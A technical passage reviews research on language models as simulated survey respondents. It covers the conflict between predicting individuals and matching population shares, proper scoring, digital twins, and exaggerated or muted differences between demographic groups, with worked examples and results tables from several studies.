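Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement, and a model has this figure but no information that distinguishes the members. It gets the most individuals right by answering "agree" for everyone. It is then right 60% of the time, but its simulated group is unanimous. If it instead answers "agree" for a random 60% of the members, the shares are right, but it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals on average.

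| How often the model answers "agree" | Individuals it gets right | Total variation from the true shares |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

More generally, let p be the share of people who agree, with p above one half, and let r be the share for whom the model answers "agree". The model's accuracy is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p), which rises steadily until r reaches 1. The total variation is |r − p|, which is zero at r = p. Both measures improve as r rises to p, but beyond that point accuracy keeps improving while the match to the population's shares gets worse.

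Suppose a question has two options and a share p of the group chooses the more popular one. Always predicting the majority answer is more accurate than drawing answers at random in the group's proportions, by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This gain is never more than 12.5 percentage points, but the error in the predicted shares can be much larger. In a group split 51 to 49, accuracy rises by about one point, while the minority's predicted share falls from 49% to zero.

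The damage can cancel out across groups, as it does for the exaggerated predictor, which gives everyone in groups A and B their group's majority answer. Such cancellation is fragile, and better information can upset it. Suppose that in another population, half the people live in towns, where 60% agree with a statement, and half live in the country, where 40% agree. Majority answers get 60% of individuals right and the overall share, 50%, exactly right. Now the model also learns whether each person is old or young:

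| Quarter of the population | Share who agree | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Older townspeople | 80% | Agree |
| Younger townspeople | 40% | Disagree |
| Older country people | 45% | Disagree |
| Younger country people | 35% | Disagree |

Accuracy rises to 65%, but the simulated share of agreement falls to 25%, although the model's probabilities were exact both before and after.

Scoring the stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule removes the conflict. For the group split 60 to 40, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while certainty that everyone agrees scores 0.40. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on forecasting real events, gives the same two figures to explain why it uses the Brier score. The forecast with the best expected score also gives the right shares. In the town and country example, learning people's ages improves the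 expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.22, and the average forecast stays at 50%.

### Turning probabilities into answers

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale and writes no text. Each model answered a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey on behalf of 100 real employees, using eleven facts about each one, such as age and position. The researchers compared several ways of getting an answer from the same probabilities: taking the most probable answer, drawing one at random according to the probabilities, or rounding the average rating. Rounding introduces a distortion of its own, because it can produce an answer to which the model gave no probability. For example, if a model gives someone an even chance of answering 1 or 5, the rounded average is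 3.

Averaged over respondents, the probabilities were much closer to the human shares than the rounded answers were. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the World Values Survey: taking only a model's most likely answer may understate how well the model fits a population.

Under a proper scoring rule, all 14 models predicted individual employees' answers worse than a forecast that repeats how often other respondents gave each answer, mainly because the models' average probabilities differed from those frequencies. A regression fitted to 163 other employees improved on the frequencies by only 1.0%, so the eleven facts were little help in predicting a person's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* also finds that models' probabilities score no better than demographic baselines. Proper scoring stops the aims of predicting individuals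 and matching the population from conflicting, but a model can still fail at both.

### Fuller profiles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested whether better predictions of individuals carry over to the population. Their framework, ReliMap, measures accuracy for individuals and total variation for the population as the model receives more information about each person. They used four tasks:

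| Question | Source | People | Information available on each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest political party in Germany | European Social Survey | 1,000 | 100 facts |
| Effect of immigrants on the country's development | World Values Survey | 9,994 | 200 facts |
| Whether churches have too much power | SocioBench, a survey benchmark | 500 | 80 facts |
| Attitude to the crash in Luckin Coffee's share price | Chinese social media | 150 | 30 earlier posts |

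The "facts" include answers to other survey questions. The last task is less reliable than the others because GPT-4o determined what counted as the correct answer for each user by reading their posts about the crash, and the researchers checked only 20 of its labels by hand.

When the eleven models were given no personal information, their total variation ranged from 0.13 to 0.83. Giving them more facts about a person usually improved accuracy, but by less and less. When the researchers measured each fact separately, a fifth of the facts contained about half of the predictive information.

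For three of the models, Wang and colleagues report how accuracy and population fit changed at each of 69 increases in the amount of information. In 18 cases (26%), one measure improved while the other worsened, and accuracy was the one that improved in 12 of these. Both measures changed by more than 5% of their previous value in only five of the 18 cases, so chance may explain some of the others. In 50 of the remaining 51 cases, both measures improved or both worsened.

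ReliMap's formula for the simulated population averages the model's probabilities for each person. In the experiments, however, the models wrote a short justification and then chose one option, always picking the most likely next token. The simulated shares therefore come from counting single answers, and the majority-answer effect can distort them.

On the immigration question, the researchers raised the share of each profile given to Qwen3-235B from 12.5% to 25%. Accuracy rose by 8.8% of its previous value, but total variation worsened from 0.197 to 0.218.

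| Effect of immigrants | Real share | Predicted with 12.5% of the profile | Predicted with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

The majority-answer effect can explain why "very good" became rarer. Someone who views immigration favourably might have a 50% chance of answering "quite good" and a 30% chance of answering "very good". A model that gives only the most likely answer will predict "quite good" for every such person. If the extra facts help the model identify these people, its accuracy rises and "quite good" replaces "very good" in its predictions.

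The shortage of "neither good nor bad" answers is harder to explain by the model choosing the likeliest answer. Real people gave this answer most often, so the simplest form of the effect would produce too many of these answers, but the model gave too few at both stages. The effect could still cause a shortage if the model rated "neither" a close second for many people, behind "quite good" for some and "quite bad" for others. But a model that underestimates how many people are neutral would produce the same pattern. Averaging the model's probabilities would help separate the two explanations, because a shortage caused only by choosing the likeliest answer would disappear. Wang and colleagues repeated the party task with some randomness in the models' answers, but they report only the accuracy, which rose in some cases and fell in others.

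### Simulating more people

Adding simulated people reduces random error in the shares but can't correct a model's systematic errors. Wang and colleagues compared simulated samples of different sizes with random samples of the real respondents. The real samples approached the true shares as they grew, while the simulated ones improved quickly at first and then levelled off at around 50 to 100 people.

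| Model, on the party question | Total variation with 10 people | 50 people | 250 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.318 | 0.163 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.380 | 0.326 | 0.313 |

The majority-answer effect is one such systematic error. In the group split 60 to 40, a model that always answers "agree" is off by 0.40 whether it simulates ten people or ten thousand. Fuller profiles can reduce the error that remains, though some models benefit much more than others. Providing all of the facts instead of 20% lowered GPT-4.1's total variation on the party question from 0.298 to 0.155, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.344 to 0.315.

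### LeWiDi-2025

The competition that Sorensen and Choi's system won had a separate task for each aim (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). LeWiDi stands for "learning with disagreements", and the data come from annotators who labelled the same texts and often disagreed. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each text, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

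| Dataset | What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Paraphrase detection | Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 |

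For the two datasets with rating scales, the organisers scored distributions by Wasserstein distance and individual labels by the average absolute error as a share of the scale's length. For the other two, they scored distributions by Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation) and individual labels by error rate. One baseline guessed at random, and another, called "most frequent", always gave the most common label or distribution in the training data.

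Fifteen teams submitted predictions. Systems share a rank when the difference between them was not statistically significant. The results on irony show how differently a system can perform on the two tasks.

| System | Error rate for individuals | Rank | Distance for distributions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 1 | 0.422 | 1 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 2 | 0.469 | 6 |
| McMaster | 0.311 | 2 | 0.439 | 3 |
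| Most frequent baseline | 0.316 | 2 | 0.518 | 8 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 6 | 0.447 | 5 |
| PromotionGo | not entered | | 0.428 | 1 |
| Random baseline | 0.499 | 10 | 0.687 | 11 |

The "most frequent" baseline ignores both the text and the annotator, yet only Opt-ICL predicted individuals significantly better, which is another example of the majority-answer effect. The baseline made a separate prediction for the distribution task. If it had tallied its single labels instead, its distance would have been 2 × 0.316 = 0.63, not much better than random guessing.

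Across all four datasets, Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter took the first three places on both tasks. All three predicted individual annotators' answers and then combined them into a distribution. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators improves predictions generally. But the irony results suggest that understanding annotators isn't essential for predicting distributions, because PromotionGo tied for first place without using any information about them. Its developers trained it directly to reduce the distance between predicted and actual distributions.

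How a system combines its individual predictions also matters. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels, took its most likely label for each new text, and counted these labels across annotators. Errors about different annotators can cancel in such a count. On a yes/no question, the distance for a text is at most twice the error rate. For DeMeVa on irony, this limit was 0.600 and the actual distance was 0.469. That was still larger than the distance for twinhter, which predicted individuals less accurately.

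Ignatev and colleagues noticed that their models often predicted unanimous labels for texts that had divided the annotators. In one exchange, someone recalls when silver rupees were a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic, although it looks like a plain question. The researchers suggest that such cases may show that complete pluralistic alignment is impossible, at least for language. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a model that gave every annotator a 40% chance of calling a reply ironic would also produce a unanimous "no" when asked only for each annotator's most likely label.

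Sorensen and Choi avoided much of this problem by keeping Opt-ICL's probabilities and using them differently for each task. For individuals, they submitted the most likely label on the yes/no datasets and the median of the predicted distribution on the rating scales, since the median has the lowest expected absolute error. For distributions, they averaged the probabilities over annotators on the irony and paraphrase datasets. On the other two datasets, mixing in the single-label predictions gave better results on the development data. The probabilities there may have been too cautious, but the improvement could also have another cause: somewhat exaggerated predictions score better on these distances when each text has only a few annotators, as in the earlier example with five votes.

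The individual scores in LeWiDi-2025 use single labels, so they can't measure whether a system's confidence is well calibrated. A system that gives an annotator a 51% chance of calling a reply ironic gets the same score as one that gives a 99% chance. The usable-information measure of Sorensen and colleagues scores them differently because it uses the log score.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* in this field is a simulation of one particular person, usually a language model whose prompt contains that person's answers to earlier questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins of 2,058 US adults, each of whom had answered over 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers withheld the answers to 88 questions and asked the twins to predict them. Most of these questions came from well-known experiments on judgement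 and from a study of buying decisions. The participants answered the same 88 questions again in a final survey.

The accuracy measure gives one point for a match on a yes/no question. On a rating scale, the score is one minus the size of the error as a fraction of the scale's length.

| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% |
| Digital twins (GPT-4.1-mini) | 71.7% |
| The same people's second answers | 81.7% |

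The twins' accuracy was therefore about 88% of the participants' consistency with themselves, a figure that later papers often repeat. But random guessing reaches 72% by the same calculation. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and the participants' consistency.

Human consistency isn't a strict ceiling on this measure either. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement each time they are asked. If they are asked twice, their answers match only 52% of the time, but a prediction of "agree" is right 60% of the time. The best possible predictor would therefore score 115% of this person's consistency.

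The twins' answers varied much less than people's on some questions. When asked about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. The majority-answer effect could produce this result, since most people accepted. It can't explain the result of another experiment, in which participants made repeated predictions. All the twins followed the strategy that gives the most correct predictions, but only about 30% of people did. The twins agreed on a minority answer, so the model was wrong about how people behave.

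*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. These studies make up the Megastudy that Ahn and colleagues later reanalysed. The 1,784 participants came from the original sample. The paper compared full twins with models given only demographics or no personal information.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
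|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Peng and colleagues computed the correlation across people for each outcome, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others also have twins that give higher answers than other twins. The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. They explain this with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If the model predicts 3 for both, each prediction is off by one point. If it predicts 3 and 5, the errors are the same size, but the two people are now in the right order.

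The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation and suggest that the model stays too close to its default answers. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to those of the people they represented.

How much spread the twins should have depends on their purpose. For simulating a population, the standard deviation should match the human one. For predicting individuals, it should be smaller, because a good predictor stays near the average when it knows little about a person. Let r be the correlation between predictions and answers, and k the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the answers. If the average prediction is right, the mean squared error, as a multiple of the variance of people's answers,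 is

1 + k² − 2kr

This is lowest when k = r. For a correlation of 0.2, it gives:

| Spread of predictions relative to people's answers (k) | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average answer) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.60 |

Ahn and colleagues found a typical spread of 0.63 in the Megastudy and 0.58 in the original Twin-2K-500 data. Twins with this spread vary too little to simulate the population and, with correlations near 0.2, too much to be the best predictions of individuals. This helps explain why the average answer to each question predicted people's answers more accurately than the twins did.

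Widening the spread of a model's answers doesn't by itself add information about any one person. Peng and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues compared its predictions with the original model's. Fine-tuning raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the part of the variation the model explained through people's particular reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

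## Exaggerated and muted differences between groups

A model whose answers vary too little overall can still exaggerate the differences between groups. This is possible because the variation in people's answers has two parts, the differences between the groups' averages and the differences among people in the same group. The share of the total that lies between groups is called η² ("eta squared"). If group g makes up a fraction w_g of the population and its answers have average m_g and variance s_g², and m is the overall average, then

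η² = between / (between + within)

between = Σ w_g(m_g − m)², within = Σ w_g s_g²

A value of 0 means that all groups have the same average answer, and 1 means that a person's group completely determines their answer. For a yes/no answer, m_g is p_g, the share of group g that agrees, and s_g² is p_g(1 − p_g).

Researchers can compute η² for people's real answers and again for a model's simulated ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, defines a *stereotyping index* as the model's η² minus the human value. In the population where 90% of group A and 10% of group B agree, the five predictors give these results:

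| Answers | "Agree" in A | "Agree" in B | Between | Within | η² | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 | |
| Correct | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.64 |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.36 |
| Muted | 60% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.60 |

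The reversed predictor has exactly the same η² as the human data, because squaring the differences discards their direction. Anyone who reports η² therefore also needs to check which group agrees more. The muted predictor's η² of 0.04 is calculated from its own simulated answers. Its forecasts still sort real people as well as the correct predictor's do, which is why they explained 64% of the variation between people, as measured by squared correlation.

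With yes/no answers, a group that becomes more unanimous also moves towards 0% or 100%, so the two parts of the variation change together. On a longer scale they can change separately. Suppose two equal groups rate a politician from 0 to 100:

| Answers | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45 and 55 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Model that moves the groups apart | 30 and 70 | 20 | 0.50 |
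| Model that makes each group's members more alike | 45 and 55 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Model that makes members more alike and narrows the gap | 48 and 52 | 2 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row shrinks the gap between the groups from 10 points to 4, yet its η² is more than eight times the human value. A high η² therefore doesn't prove that a model has widened the gap.

The majority-answer effect also raises η². If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the true η² is 0.01. A model that estimates both percentages exactly but gives everyone their group's most likely answer produces an η² of 1.

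### A test against demographic baselines

*When Synthetic Users Fail* applied the index to ten questions asked between 2016 and 2024 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and to 16 questions asked in 63 countries in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 100 respondents per question. The prompt listed a respondent's demographics, including political views and party for the General Social Survey and country for the World Values Survey. It then asked for either the answer that specific person would give or the probability of each answer.

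The researchers' main baseline was the demographic lookup table described earlier. For Americans, its narrowest groups were people with the same education, race, sex and political views. They also fitted a logistic regression using all the demographics in the prompt.

For the US survey, accuracy is the fraction of individuals whose exact answer the model predicted, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the predicted and actual shares of each answer.

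| Predictor | Accuracy, single answers | Accuracy, probabilities | Divergence, single answers | Divergence, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.589 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.569 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Demographic table | 0.589 | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.622 | | | |

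When the models stated probabilities, their overall shares were close to the public's. But none of them beat the table at predicting individuals, and all fell short of the regression. Among the single-answer results, Llama-3.1-8B had the closest overall shares and the lowest accuracy. (Its figures for stated probabilities cover only the 43% of its replies that were usable.)

Proper scores gave the same ranking. The models' log loss on the US survey ranged from 0.84 to 1.03, compared with about 0.81 for the table. Their Brier scores, summed over the answer options, ranged from 0.52 to 0.62, compared with 0.50. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of individuals, and the models' single answers were right about 17% to 25%. Exact matches are hard on many of those questions because they have ten-point scales, but the models' average error in scale points was also larger than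 the table's.

The baselines used real answers to the same questions, which the models didn't have, and the prompts contained only demographics. The result shows that these models predicted people's answers from demographics less accurately than a simple regression did. It doesn't show how well they could predict answers with more information about each person.

### How much the models exaggerated

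The models exaggerated political differences the most. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real answers on whether it is better for men to achieve outside the home and women to look after the family. In the models' answers, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in the models' answers.

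These are extreme cases. The median stereotyping index over all the pairs of a question and a demographic characteristic was much smaller:

| Model | US survey, single answers | US survey, probabilities | World Values Survey, single answers | World Values Survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
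| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | mostly unusable |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.05 |

The majority-answer effect may account for some of this, because a prompt that asks for one person's answer encourages the model to give the most likely one. Llama-3.3-70B's index fell when the researchers asked for probabilities. On the US survey, however, the index for both Claude models was slightly higher with probabilities, so the effect can't be the whole explanation. Using a more capable model didn't help either, since Sonnet's index was higher than Haiku's in every column.

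Small samples also inflate the index. Even if k groups don't differ, the averages of small samples from them will differ by chance, and the expected η² for n independent answers is (k − 1)/(n − 1). With seven categories of political views and 100 people, that is about 0.06. The researchers computed the human η² from thousands of respondents, so chance adds almost nothing to it. Sample size could therefore account for much of a median index of 0.03 to 0.10. The problem could be worse when the groups are countries, because if about 90 people came from 30 countries, chance alone would give an η² of about 0.33.

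The researchers report that most of the individual indices differ significantly from zero, but their tests resample the same respondents, which doesn't remove the bias. The bias should be smaller for stated probabilities, because each person contributes a whole distribution instead of one answer. The fairest conclusion is that the models exaggerated some politically charged differences enormously, but the typical exaggeration is uncertain and may be small.

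### Choosing a target segment

Companies and campaigns use simulated respondents to decide which part of the public to target. *When Synthetic Users Fail* estimated how often the models would mislead them. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of every segment at the high end of the answer scale, then compared the highest and lowest segments. With single answers from Sonnet, the results were:

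| Result | US survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of the simulated gap relative to the real one | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Model picks the wrong segment as highest | 50% | 72% |

On 28% of the World Values Survey comparisons, Sonnet also produced a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was at most 10. For example, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but Sonnet's simulated respondents differed by 74.

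A campaign that relied on these answers could write separate messages for groups that hold nearly the same views. The error rates are probably too high, though, because gaps between the highest and lowest of several small groups tend to be large by chance. If 100 people divide equally among seven segments, each really split 50–50, the highest and lowest will differ by about 36 points on average. Picking the wrong segment also matters little when the real segments are nearly tied. The 74-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 60 to 86 points.

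### Two meanings of "flattening"

These findings seem to contradict the common complaint that models flatten groups, mostly because people use "flatten" for two different errors. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) says that work since 2023 has consistently found that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups.

Wang and others (2025), as summarised in *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), use "flattening" to mean portraying a group as more uniform than it is. This reduces the variation within groups, so it raises η² even when the group averages are right. A model that flattens groups in this sense can therefore also overstate how much group membership matters. Wang and others also identified *misportrayal*, in which a model asked to speak as a member of a group gives an outsider's picture of it.

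*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) uses "flattening" to mean that differences between groups shrink towards zero. On any one question, this is the opposite of exaggerating the difference, but a model can flatten differences on some questions and exaggerate them on others.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and show too little variety within them, with some answers nearly universal. The respondents were digital twins of real panel members, and their errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults, according to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) compared many models with a US election survey and also found that the models relied heavily on partisan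 stereotypes.

Demographic prompts can hide the variety within groups because they can describe different people identically. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two white women aged 67, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200. A model that gives its single best guess will give the same figure for both.

### When models make groups too similar

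Wang, Shan and Ku found that models mostly understate the differences between groups. They used a Pew survey on economic inequality and the US part of an international survey on national identity. Eleven open-weight models received eight of each respondent's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic facts, and predicted the answers to other questions. The researchers calculated each option's probability and averaged it within groups. For comparison, they fitted a regression for each question to other respondents' answers, using the same information.

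They then looked at about 1,280 comparisons in the Pew survey in which two groups really differed by at least 5 percentage points. With the demographic facts in the prompt, the median model's differences were only about a fifth of the real size. The regression recovered about three quarters. The models did much better on differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on differences in attitudes:

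| Type of difference | Number of comparisons | Reproduced by the median model | Reproduced by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes | 807 | 22% | 77% |

A difference counts as reproduced if the simulated difference is also at least 5 points, in the right direction and statistically reliable. About one in nine of the differences that the models showed clearly were in the wrong direction. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models put atheists above Catholics. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family but didn't close the gap. Wang, Shan and Ku also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew survey. The best of all the models reproduced about 60% of the differences,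 compared with 82% for the regression.

They also tested where the models' group differences came from. They kept each respondent's own earlier answers in the prompt but replaced the demographic facts with another respondent's. The simulated answers mostly followed the substituted demographics. If the models had been relying on the earlier answers, the real groups should still have differed. In the Pew survey, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model's answers, the difference between these two groups was 51 points when the researchers grouped respondents by substituted income and 2 points when they grouped them by actual income.

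A researcher who checks whether a simulation reproduces known group differences could therefore approve a model that mostly repeats its associations with each label. The regression's predictions also depended partly on the borrowed labels, but more on the respondents' own answers.

### Why the results point in different directions

The Pew Research Center's twins exaggerated group differences, while the models in *Necessary for What?* muted them, although both received demographics and earlier answers. One likely reason is how the researchers obtained the answers. The Pew twins gave one answer each, so the majority-answer effect could turn a common view into a nearly unanimous one. Averaging probabilities avoids this. Wang, Shan and Ku suggest other ways of obtaining answers might enlarge the small differences they found. The two studies also used different models and questions, so comparing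 them can't establish why their results differed.

The earlier answers in the prompt are a less likely explanation. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed them, the models reproduced 40% of the Pew differences, about the same share as before.

Another possible reason is that their models often put too much probability on the same option for everybody. Without the demographic facts, the models' overall shares were off by 22 to 51 percentage points, and adding the facts barely helped. A model that gives nearly everyone a 95% chance of choosing the same option can show only small differences between groups.

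A study's findings also depend on which comparisons it includes. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only cases in which real groups differed noticeably, whereas *When Synthetic Users Fail* included cases in which they hardly differed. Suppose a model predicts a 15-point gap between conservatives and liberals on every question. A study of questions where the real gap is 2 points would find that the model exaggerates differences (stereotyping), while a study of questions where the real gap is 40 points would find that it mutes them (flattening).

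### Where each error enters a proper score

Getting the size or direction of a group difference wrong adds to the reliability term of a proper score, while erasing the difference reduces the resolution term.

Underestimating the variety within a group can worsen either the reliability term or the resolution term. Suppose 70% of each group agrees with a statement and a model is certain that everyone does. The model isn't exaggerating a difference between groups, but its reliability term is 0.3² = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.30 instead of the 0.21 it would get by forecasting 70% for everyone. If the model does forecast 70% for everyone, but the prompts contain facts that would separate the people who agree from those who don't, it loses resolution by ignoring them.

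Recalibration can correct only the reliability term, and a single adjustment for all questions may not do even that. Raising the temperature enough to shrink a false divide over banks would also shrink the differences in attitudes that a model already understates. Correcting each question separately requires human answers to that question.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports total scores without separating out miscalibration, so it is unclear how much of the models' deficit came from it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng conclude that a model playing an individual adds no information beyond that person's demographics. But their scores don't even show that the model used demographics poorly to tell people apart. A model that ranked people as well as the table did would still score worse if its probabilities were too extreme.

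### Direct questions and fine-tuning

Asking a model directly what share of a group holds each opinion may replace exaggerated differences between groups with muted ones. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that this method usually predicted group opinion better than simulating individuals. But the stated shares consistently made ideological groups, especially liberals, look less united than they were. The narrow range of simulated individuals' answers is an advantage when a group is close to unanimous.

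Models can also get the direction of group differences right even when their answers vary too little. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did. Yet their answers predicted which of 21 questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four groupings tested. That may be enough for someone choosing survey questions, who doesn't need to know the size of each difference.

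Fine-tuning on survey answers improves some of these results. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that its survey-trained models were more accurate than the comparison models in every demographic segment. More accurate models could still exaggerate differences between groups, though, because the exaggerated predictor gets as many individuals right as any predictor that knows only their group.

Dahiya, who works for a company that sells simulated audiences, trained a separate model for each of several hundred clusters of people with similar writing. The median cluster scored 0.775 on a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the real one. The score reflects the accuracy of individual answers, and a model can score well while making everyone in a cluster too similar. Dahiya acknowledges this limitation of the measure in general.

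*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measured variety within groups directly. The researchers trained four models on three large opinion surveys, with a demographic group in each prompt, and used a ratio that equals 1 when a model's answers are as varied as they should be. After about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey. This is strong evidence that training can correct the amount of variety within a group, but a model can get the variety right without predicting which answer each group prefers. In the two-group population, for example, the reversed predictor gets each group's preferred answer wrong but has exactly the right amount of variety, since it still predicts that nine tenths of each group agree.

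## How one person's opinions fit together

A model could reproduce every group's answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a population supports a carbon tax and half supports free school meals. The two views could always coincide, be unrelated or never coincide:

| | Support both | Only the tax | Only the meals | Neither | Correlation |
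|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Never coincide | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | −1 |

Suppose half of voters support each of two policies. A party campaigning on both would please half of voters if the same people support both, a quarter if support for one is unrelated to support for the other, and nobody if everyone who supports one opposes the other. Separate polls on the two policies would give identical results in all three cases.

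Knowing the shares within groups helps only when the groups differ a lot. With the earlier shares of 90% in group A and 10% in group B, the answers to two such statements must have a correlation of at least 0.6. With shares of 55% and 45%, the correlation could be anything from −0.8 to 1.

Political scientists call how closely a person's opinions are linked *constraint*. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that constraint is weak in most citizens, who form their opinions issue by issue, and much stronger in the few who follow politics closely. Later researchers attributed part of the apparent instability in people's answers to measurement error, but Converse's basic point still matters for simulation, because a realistic simulated public should contain many people whose opinions don't follow any party's programme.

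### Correlations between group averages

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small language model, Phi-3 Mini, answer like members of a group. One was persona prompting, such as telling the model to answer as a person born and raised in Germany. The other was OpinionGPT, whose developers had fine-tuned versions of the model on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. The researchers asked each version 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each, for ten subgroups defined by sex, age, politics or region. Fine-tuning came closer to the share of people giving each answer in eight of the ten subgroups, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219 for persona prompting.

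They then tested which questions' answers vary together. They left out 18 questions whose answers have no order and averaged each subgroup's answers to every other question. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the averages across the ten subgroups. This gave one table of correlations for the humans and one for each method.

| Compared with the human table | Similarity of pattern (higher is better) | Typical error in a correlation (lower is better) |
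|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled among subgroups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human data against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

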